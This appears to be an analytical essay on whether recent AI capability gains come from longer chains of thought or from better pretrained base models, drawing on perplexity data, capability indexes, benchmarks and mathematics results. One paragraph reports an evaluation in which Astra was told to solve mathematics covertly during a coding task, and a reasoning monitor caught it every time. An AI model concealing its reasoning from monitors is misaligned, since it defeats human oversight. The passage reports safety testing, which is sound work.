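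draganover's compilation, published on 5 December 2026, draws on OpenAI's data and other evidence to argue that lower perplexity reliably improves what models can do without verbalising their reasoning. Barlark's summary gives two of its results. The post estimates that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes, which is in line with AISI's figure for Astra. It also includes a check on 25 open-weight models, using perplexity on one alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages. Private text is a good choice for this purpose because the models are unlikely to have memorised it.

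Pretraining may not account for all of Astra's gain. According to Barlark, OpenAI included Astra when it fitted its trend line, which made the model look typical. When draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. These numbers don't translate into precise probabilities, because the spread around a line fitted to a few models is uncertain. But they do suggest that something besides pretraining changed with Astra, and the most discussed candidate is its architecture.

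### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs its intermediate result through some of its layers more than once before producing each token. This lets it do more sequential steps of computation per token without adding parameters or writing extra tokens.

Suppose an ordinary model has 40 layers, and a looped model also has 40 but runs 30 of them three times. For each token, the ordinary model does 40 layers of computation and the looped model does 100 (10 + 3 × 30). If each writes 1,000 tokens, their budgets are equal by token count, but the looped model has done 2.5 times as much computation. The ordinary model would have to write about 2,500 tokens to match that.

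Shortly before Astra's release, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had built it as a looped transformer. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reviews that report and OpenAI's response, in which Pachocki complained of "confused reporting" and said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That limits how much Astra could loop, but doesn't settle whether it loops at all. Raschka thinks the journalist may have misunderstood the method or meant a different one, and in December draganover still wrote that Astra was "reportedly" looped. The claim is plausible but rests on one news report.

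The review puts Astra at three or four loops, a guess that assumes its stack of layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's, so that a few repetitions would keep the total within Pachocki's limit. The number of loops varies widely among published looped models. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training, and its developers ran it with up to 64. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, a larger model from July 2026, uses two. Researchers have usually found that, for the same compute, extra parameters help more than extra loops.

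A few loops could still matter. The same author worked on an earlier study of open-weight models, in which a model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon without a chain of thought. If that held for Astra, being about 2.3 times as deep as GPT-5.6 Sol would explain the whole rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. But the models in that study also differed in other ways, and the author expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep either model is.

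If Astra is looped or simply larger than GPT-5.5, part of its lead could come from test-time compute other than thinking tokens. Raschka points out that moving from GPT-5.6 Luna to the larger Sol would have the same effect as looping, since both changes put more calculation into each token and may reduce the number of tokens a model needs. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of a related quantity, how much step-by-step work a model can do without putting it into words. Developers could publish this measure for their models, which would show differences in depth that token counts don't reflect.

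### Filler tokens

Extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning. The Astra testers added a line of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) to the end of some questions and still required an immediate answer. Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by 9.5 points with 100 of these filler tokens and by 12.4 with 500. A thousand helped no more than 500. On GPQA Diamond the gain was about 4 points at most. On a test of numerical strategy the filler lowered the score, with ten tokens lowering it by 14 points.

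The filler gives the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel, but no more sequential steps. Models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler, which suggests that newer models have become better at using spare positions. A long question may therefore improve an answer because of its length, regardless of the information in it, and a count of output tokens would not include that extra computation.

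### Gains with and without written reasoning

Long chains of thought still provide far more sequential computation than deeper models do. The review of Astra's architecture cites researcher Fabien Roger's estimate that one pass through GPT-3 involves about 400 sequential operations. Doubling the model's depth would allow about 800, while writing 1,000 tokens at the original depth allows about 400,000. Astra's horizon of roughly half an hour is consistent with this, because a horizon measures how long people take, and a model may recall or calculate in parallel what a person works out slowly.

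A test in OpenAI's system card is consistent with this. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 output tokens, and told it to solve them secretly while working on a programming task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read its reasoning and actions detected the mathematics every time. Astra apparently could not solve problems this difficult without visible working.

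Comparing growth rates with and without written reasoning gives a rough idea of how much of the general trend depends on it. On METR's software tasks, where models may reason freely, the longest time horizons have recently doubled about every three months, a rate of about 16 times a year. Greenblatt found a nine-month doubling time without a chain of thought, a rate of about 2.5 times a year. The tasks and periods differ, so the comparison is imprecise, and it does not establish that extra tokens caused the faster growth.

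On some tests, however, newer models no longer need written reasoning. Astra scored 92% on ARC-AGI-1 without it, while o3 scored 88% in its most expensive run. The testers may have used different puzzles for the two models, and Astra may have seen some of its puzzles during training. If the result holds on new puzzles, Astra does in one pass what took o3 an enormous token budget less than two years earlier.

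Thinking tokens can make two generations look more alike. On GPQA Diamond, Astra scores 89% without written reasoning, 25 points more than GPT-5.5. Writing out its reasoning can add at most 11 points to Astra's score but up to 36 to GPT-5.5's, so the gap will shrink if GPT-5.5 gains more than 11. Long tasks show the opposite pattern. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, for example, newer models pulled further ahead as the token budget grew.

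## Long-run trends in capability scores and base-model quality

Two measures that cover several years of model releases give context for the tests without written reasoning. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, reflects everything that helps a model do well, including long chains of thought. Log-perplexity reflects only the base model's prediction error, before any reasoning training. If ECI scores rise while log-perplexity stays the same, the improvement must have come after pretraining. If log-perplexity falls, the models have improved in a way that extra thinking tokens cannot explain.

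### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

No single benchmark can track progress for long. GPT-4 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for current models, and current models get nearly everything right on the tests that once challenged GPT-4. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks and links them through models that took more than one. If an old model took tests A and B and a new model took tests B and C, their results on B help place A and C on the same scale.

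*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, sets out the method, which resembles item response theory. Examiners use that theory to compare students who sat different exams. The calculation estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. In a standard version of the theory, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.1. Models with capabilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The last ten points of capability add less to the benchmark score than the ten before, because the score is approaching its ceiling, but they count equally in the index.

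Epoch AI explains that only the differences between ECI values are meaningful. The scale sets the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though this assumes the statistical model is right.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not hold the token budget constant. Epoch AI's data include Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 64,000-token thinking budget and GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting, alongside older chat models that had no thinking mode. A rise in the ECI can therefore come from better models, larger budgets or both.

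### The change of pace in 2024

The best ECI score has risen much faster since 2024. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the leading models without reasoning training. An earlier analysis, which ended in December 2025, fitted two connected lines to 17 record-setting models. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year on the first line to 15.5 on the second, and the 90% interval for the ratio of the second slope to the first was 1.3 to 3.1.

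That earlier fit put the change in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first version of o1, and even its 90% interval ended before the release, on 19 August 2024. Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration, because the early date may be a result of the method. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so the fit could not show a sudden jump. Its newer analysis fits separate lines, and on the day of o1's first release the reasoning line is almost 5 points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A jump in September followed by faster growth could therefore look like a bend several months earlier.

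A broader comparison supports the link with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. Three measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and growing two to three times as fast. However, some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

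Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, which is based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that RL has not focused on such restricted conditions. The limit on attempts could also matter, since it keeps newer models from using a large budget for many rounds of testing and repair. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so they could easily fail to show a real acceleration.

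The three measures that accelerated also overlap in what they test. They rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply, so they are not independent evidence that AI improved faster at everything.

None of these fits can separate the effect of thinking tokens from that of training. Epoch AI points out that developers expanded test-time compute, used more RL and began training models to write reasoning tokens within the same few months. One would expect a change in slope at that time whether longer answers or better training caused most of the gain.

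### How much the "Pro" versions add

The same data allow a small test of extra compute, because Epoch AI scores OpenAI's "Pro" versions separately. The Pro versions of o3 and GPT-5 each scored less than half a point above the standard versions. The difference was about 2 points for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and 3 points for GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, even 3 points equals less than three months of progress.

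These Pro versions are part of the frontier trend. The best OpenAI score rose by 19 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and 3 of those points came from switching to a Pro version. The uncertainty is large, because the 90% interval for a single model usually extends 2 or 3 points in each direction. The comparison also starts from standard versions that already think at length, so it does not measure what thinking adds to a model that would otherwise answer at once. Still, it suggests that giving a finished model even more compute contributes only a small part of the trend.

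### One speed-up at OpenAI and another at Anthropic

The overall frontier can hide differences between companies. In November 2026, nostalgebraist separated the ECI trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast and soon held most of the records, so the overall trend became almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not increase in 2024, but it also roughly doubled in late 2025. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either acceleration, its new rate exceeded OpenAI's, and it caught up.

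Many people attribute the later change to AI assistance. By late 2025, coding agents were good enough to do part of the work of building new models, which could shorten development and let researchers try more ideas. Nobody proposed this explanation for the 2024 change, because agents were not yet good enough.

nostalgebraist suggests a simpler account in which both changes have the same cause. Large-scale RL for reasoning reached OpenAI first and Anthropic about a year later. In support, nostalgebraist notes that the frontier did not double its speed twice, which would have made it four times as fast as the original trend. Each company doubled its speed once. If coding agents were responsible for the second change, one might expect OpenAI, which also has strong agents, to have sped up again around the same time.

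A rough calculation from Epoch AI's scores fits part of this account. Anthropic's best score rose by 20 points in the 19 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 13 points a year. It then rose by 16 points in just over eight months, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 22 points a year. But within that first period, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor from four months earlier, and the best score rose by less than 3 points over the next five months. So Anthropic already got a jump from reasoning in early 2025. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, the later acceleration must come from using more RL rather than from using it for the first time.

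Anthropic's internal version of the index can also be read in several ways. METR published a graph of it that shows a steep recent rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph without trend lines and with different groups of models. dprkay favors an explanation in which scores jumped substantially when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model family above its Opus line, and progress was then moderately faster as staff used Mythos internally. A slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data well. METR's argument against a jump alone doesn't rule out a jump combined with a steeper slope.

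The two indexes may also measure somewhat different things. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, and that mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's. If so, an acceleration in agentic work could appear earlier or more strongly in Anthropic's index.

The explanations have different consequences for the "just think more" argument. Reasoning RL gives a model both better habits and longer chains of thought, so it leaves statement 2 open. A larger model such as Mythos may improve without writing more tokens. AI assistance speeds up development, and the resulting improvements could be of any kind. The ECI alone does not distinguish between these explanations, so a measure of the base model is useful.

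### What log-perplexity measures

To measure log-perplexity, a tester gives a base model text it has not seen and looks up the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same for every other token, and averages the results.

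Suppose a model gives the correct next token probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% at three places in a text.

| Probability of the correct token | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.77 |

A perfect prediction contributes zero, and a confident mistake contributes a large number. An average of 0.77 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 46%, since e^(−0.77) = 0.46. (Perplexity itself is e^0.77, or about 2.2. Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss.)

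In the test, the model assigns probabilities to text that somebody else wrote, without working through a problem in words or producing an answer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also stresses that the result does not depend on RL, which comes later. Developers can use the result to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

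Log-perplexity is still only an indirect measure of ability. It averages over millions of tokens, including spelling, punctuation and routine code as well as the few places where a good prediction requires understanding. Du and colleagues found that earlier models did no better than guessing on some tests until their prediction error fell below a certain point, so equal reductions in log-perplexity can have very different effects on what a model can do.

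### OpenAI's base-model scores

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published scores for the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques use the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large body of data, so training better predictors is central to progress in AI. He proposes log-perplexity as a measure companies could share when setting safety standards.

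overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the scores. The table adds the typical probability that each one implies for the correct token.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |

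Small differences per token compound over a passage. A reduction of 0.15 per token, as between the last two rows, makes an average 100-token passage about 3 million times as probable under the newer model (e^15). According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also says that chain of thought does not reduce perplexity, so OpenAI could not have achieved these improvements by letting its models think for longer.

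In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis written with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, it falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the older rate. OpenAI published scores for 13 models, and they left out of the fit a point for an unreleased internal model.

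Progress before 2026 was uneven as well as slow. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered log-perplexity by 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls in the nearly four years before the bend, which leaves very little improvement between GPT-4 and the bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little difference in the chart between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-4.5 is the main exception in the earlier period.

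### GPT-4.5 as a natural experiment

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It had a larger base model than GPT-4o but no reasoning training, so it is an unusual test of what a better base model can do without long chains of thought. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 137.6, about 8 points more than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. That made it the best model without reasoning training on Epoch AI's list. But o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, scored 142.7.

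The opposite case is a reasoning model with an unchanged base. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's current scores for them are 129 and 147. OpenAI's work after pretraining therefore added about 18 to 22 points, at least twice as much as GPT-4.5 gained with its larger base model. Lorica credits RL with much of the gain, though o3 also wrote far more tokens than GPT-4o.

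Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 does not isolate the effect of model size, because OpenAI changed other things too. Its later chat model GPT-4.1, which was much cheaper to use, reached almost the same ECI, at 137.5, so some of the 8-point gain may have come from better data or better training after pretraining. The comparison also doesn't measure how much a larger base model helps once it has learned to reason. A base model that predicts text better may make each step in a long chain of reasoning more reliable, and because errors compound, that could matter much more on long tasks than on short questions.

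### Two periods of progress at OpenAI

Some pairs of OpenAI models have similar base-model scores, so comparing them shows how much the ECI rose without much change in log-perplexity. The table combines Mowshowitz's and Lorica's comparisons of base models with Epoch AI's scores.

| Models with similar base-model scores | Time between releases | ECI of each | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | 33 months | 126.2 and 153.3 | 27.1 |
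| GPT-4o and o3 | 11 months | 128.8 and 147.1 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 14 months | 137.6 and 158.7 | 21.0 |

From 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. Mowshowitz attributes this progress to later training and the shift to reasoning models. This period, which includes the releases of o1 and o3, best fits the argument that new models improve mostly because they use more test-time compute.

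The third pair gives a hint of how much of the gain depended on thinking. Epoch AI also scores GPT-5.5 Instant, a version of GPT-5.5 for quick replies, at 143.6, which is 6 points above GPT-4.5 but 15 points below the full GPT-5.5. If Instant has the same base model as GPT-5.5, most of the 21-point gain appears only when the model can think at length. But Instant may be a smaller model, and its size would then explain some of the gap. Even with the same base, the 15 points would include the effect of training GPT-5.5 to use long chains of thought, so they are not an estimate of what GPT-4.5 would have gained from more tokens.

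Progress since early 2026 has come from a different source, the rapid improvement of OpenAI's base models. Giving an older model the same token budget does not make up for its weaker base, so statement 2 becomes less plausible as a full account of recent gains. The improvement also fits the results without written reasoning, since draganover found that models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought.

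Growth in the ECI has accelerated much less than improvement in log-perplexity. OpenAI's standard models gained about 10 points a year from o3 to GPT-5.2, and about 13 to 14 a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Each model's score has an error margin of 2 or 3 points, so the two rates may be the same, and they certainly don't differ by a factor of seven. Epoch AI's data end before the GPT-6 models, so they may not include the largest base-model gains. Alternatively, gains from RL may have slowed as gains from pretraining grew, which would leave the total rate about the same.

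### Possible errors in the perplexity trend

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out test set is small. A small test set might by chance contain text that particular models predict unusually well.

A change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, could also distort the comparison. GPT-4's tokenizer had about 100,000 different tokens and GPT-4o's had about 200,000. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Suppose GPT-4's 0.91 was the average over a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer divided the text into 950 tokens, an equally good model would have the same total but an average of 0.96. It would look about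 0.05 worse, which is more than two years of change at the older rate.

This kind of error would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so OpenAI's base models may have improved more in 2023 and 2024 than the chart shows. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again and the newer tokens were shorter. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would avoid the problem.

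The test text may favour recent models. It comes from OpenAI's code, and Ord has objected that developers now train their models with more emphasis on code. A newer model could predict this text much better without having improved as much on other subjects. Memorisation is unlikely, though, because the code is private.

In reply to Pachocki, Kaplan published a curve for Anthropic's models, in which loss also falls over time. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI's long-term improvement is only a quirk of its test set. The curve does not confirm the sudden bend in early 2026, which may be specific to OpenAI.

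In a further objection, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the measurements but argues that the bend is mostly delayed work arriving at once. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as bringing together two years of research. OpenAI had also accumulated more computing power than its earlier base models used, so it could follow Spud with several larger training runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. That is long enough for a large training run, which outside observers usually estimate takes three to four months.

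gw does not claim that this is definitely right, but calls it the explanation that others need to beat. If it is right, the rate of 0.156 a year will probably not last, because a company can clear a backlog only once. The base models of 2026 would still be much better than those of 2025, so the objection affects forecasts more than it affects the explanation of recent gains.

### Ivanov's regression on open models

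The OpenAI comparisons involve few models from one company. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) applies the same idea to a larger group of open-weight models, whose base versions anyone can download and test. It examines how fast reasoning models improve when base-model quality stays constant.

He used 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. These were all the open reasoning models that had both an ECI score and an available base model, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. He measured each base model's log-perplexity on text published after the models' training data ended and adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted an equation of this form:

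ECI = constant + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The number c is how many more points a model scores than one released a year earlier with the same log-perplexity. Ivanov estimates c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI scores.

For comparison, he calculated that the best open reasoning models had improved by 13.3 points a year overall. The 6.9 points a year is 52% of that, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If two open models come out a year apart and their base models are equally good, the later one should score about 7 points higher. If the later one instead keeps up with the open frontier, it should score about 13 points higher, with the additional 6 or so points associated with a better base model.

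The method addresses some of the objections to OpenAI's chart. Adjusting for tokenizers removes one source of error, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured log-perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of other material. This suggests that the choice of code matters less than Ord feared, at least for open models. The estimate shifted more with other choices, such as using only one company's models, though 52% stayed within the error bars every time.

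Ivanov does not know whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. He was interested in Pachocki's proposal to slow AI development with shared limits on perplexity. If the figure does apply, such limits could at most cut the rate of progress roughly in half. They might achieve less, because companies would then put more effort into everything that perplexity does not capture. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised the same concern about companies turning to RL. A company could also raise its model's perplexity artificially. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be very capable.

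### Why the 52% is not the share due to longer thinking

The 6.9 points a year include every improvement that does not show up in the base model's prediction error. These include longer chains of thought, better RL methods, harder training problems, worked examples from stronger models and training in tool use. A model could gain from any of the last four while writing the same number of tokens or fewer. Ivanov's equation does not include token use, so it cannot separate the effect of longer chains of thought from the effects of the other improvements.

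For these open models, 52% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the contribution of longer thinking than to an estimate of it. The limit is not strict, because if developers also gave the better base models larger thinking budgets, the equation could attribute some of the benefit of extra tokens to lower perplexity. A better base model may also make better use of a long chain of thought, which an equation that only adds the two effects cannot represent.

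The figure also leaves out the largest single change, the jump from chat models to reasoning models, because all 19 models in the regression were reasoning models. o3 scores 18 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two have similar base models and are less than a year apart. That is far more than Ivanov's 6.9 points a year. Introducing long reasoning may have produced a large gain that later generations cannot repeat, even if thinking longer accounted for most of that gain.

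## Individual achievements and failures

People who call a new model different in kind usually have a particular feat in mind, such as the proof of a famous conjecture. To judge such a feat, it helps to know how much test-time compute it took, whether anyone gave an older model as much, and whether the scaffold also changed, but all three are known in only a few cases.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. People can solve every game. According to The Decoder, the score for each level is the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the AI needs, squared. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 25%. Thinking before a move doesn't lower the score, but trying moves at random lowers it a lot.

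At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. Mowshowitz reported that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter built for OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this difference to the test setup.

The most detailed cost figures are for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score on unpublished games and the total cost of the run at each effort setting.

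| Effort | Standard scaffold | Cost of run | OpenAI's adapter | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra's best standard run cost about $475 per game across the set's 55 games, and its 99.9% run cost about $340. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $18 per completed game, so Astra cost about 19 to 27 times as much as a person. But on METR's software tasks, successful runs cost only a few percent as much as a person.

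On the standard scaffold, Astra's score rose with effort from "low" upwards, as expected under statement 1. But the run at maximum effort was also the cheapest, probably because Astra needed fewer moves when it thought more about each one. More thinking similarly reduced the number of calls in Sun and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.6-luna.

The scaffold made a larger difference than the effort setting. OpenAI's adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, while the standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model saves. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the "none" effort setting, 34 points above its best standard result. The gain did not come from using more tokens, since Astra used 49% fewer with the adapter on the games it solved under both conditions.

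GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 7.8% on the standard scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared this with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different scaffold. On the standard scaffold, Astra leads by 55 points. In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and condense its history. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that this raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens sixfold. With similar help, Astra scored above 96% on games reportedly harder than the public ones. So a better scaffold greatly helped both models, but it doesn't explain the gap between them.

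A different scaffold may have done more for an older Claude model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own software, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. If the two results cover comparable games, Opus 5 could already play them, but the standard scaffold kept it from doing so. Its result would also exceed Fable 5.2's 79%. This supports a version of statement 3 in which the older model gets better software as well as more tokens, though Strands Agents was testing its own product.

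Small teams have also scored highly with purpose-built systems. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using a system that anyone can run offline. A high score on this benchmark therefore does not require a frontier model, at least when developers can design the whole system around the games.

### Open problems in mathematics

On 4 December 2026, OpenAI published six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. One such sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, and the release includes a proof that one exists, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check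 every step.

OpenAI attributes the papers to an unnamed internal model, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), which gives no figure for the compute. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*, adds that OpenAI describes the collection as "raw research data" and has not released the model. Outsiders therefore cannot compare it with an older model on the same problem at equal compute budgets.

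In the main paper, at least, the model completed a line of attack that mathematicians had already begun. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recognises it as a research programme that Morrison had helped to develop, based on mathematical objects called lasagna modules. The Lean proof takes a different route, through monopoles. The result is a qualitative gain in that every earlier attempt had failed, but it does not show how much of the success came from a better model and how much from a long search.

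OpenAI disclosed more about an earlier release. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, 6 October 2026) states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result.

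Those costs exclude failed attempts. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions, which is about 234, or one for every 17 problems attempted. If an unsuccessful attempt cost as much as a successful one, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. That is still cheap for an open research problem, and it buys far too little compute for brute force to be a likely explanation of most of the results.

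The hardest problems sometimes received much more compute. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. It used 10,000 agents and took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). If all the agents worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours. OpenAI's October announcement links its results to the same internal model, so one model apparently produced proofs using amounts of compute that differed by several orders of magnitude. Leech and colleagues also think one October result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, took far more than three hours, because OpenAI did not obtain it by its standard procedure.

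An earlier proof came from a model that was told to delegate work to as many as 64 parallel copies of itself. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who read the instructions for Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, found that most of the prompt served to make the model put in enough effort. By October, a single agent was usually enough. The newer model may have needed less help, but the problems were different, so the comparison is weak evidence.

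In August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra on problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) puts the cost at less than $2,000 for each result, while Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* puts it at about $2,000 for all ten. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a rough test of a rival model. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said after OpenAI's announcement that the public version of Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access.

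If so, about half of the results required nothing unique to Astra. They may have gone unsolved until August mainly because nobody had given a capable model the problem and enough time. The other half could reflect a real difference between the models, or Fable might have solved them with a second day. OpenAI's chief scientist links such results to better base models, which would support a real difference between generations. However, neither company has published capability curves for these ten problems.

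### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of agents wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean with about six billion output tokens, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the plan closely followed his proof. According to Anthropic's technical report, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

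Six billion tokens would cost about $300,000 at $50 per million, the price that Franzen's figures imply for the previous Fable version. Input tokens would add to the bill. But the proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, so the total comes to about 200,000 output tokens per theorem, which a single agent can produce in an ordinary long run. Greenblatt distinguishes between bigger tasks and more thinking, and the total here is large mainly because the task was big. The human alternative was also expensive. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard held a five-year grant to do the same work.

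The agents needed a scaffold, the Prove2Me platform, which divides a large theorem into small ones and records which depend on which. Earlier attempts without it failed because agents lost track of these dependencies and duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The platform let the agents use billions of tokens productively. Lean checked each piece, so an agent that failed could retry a small theorem without restarting the whole proof.

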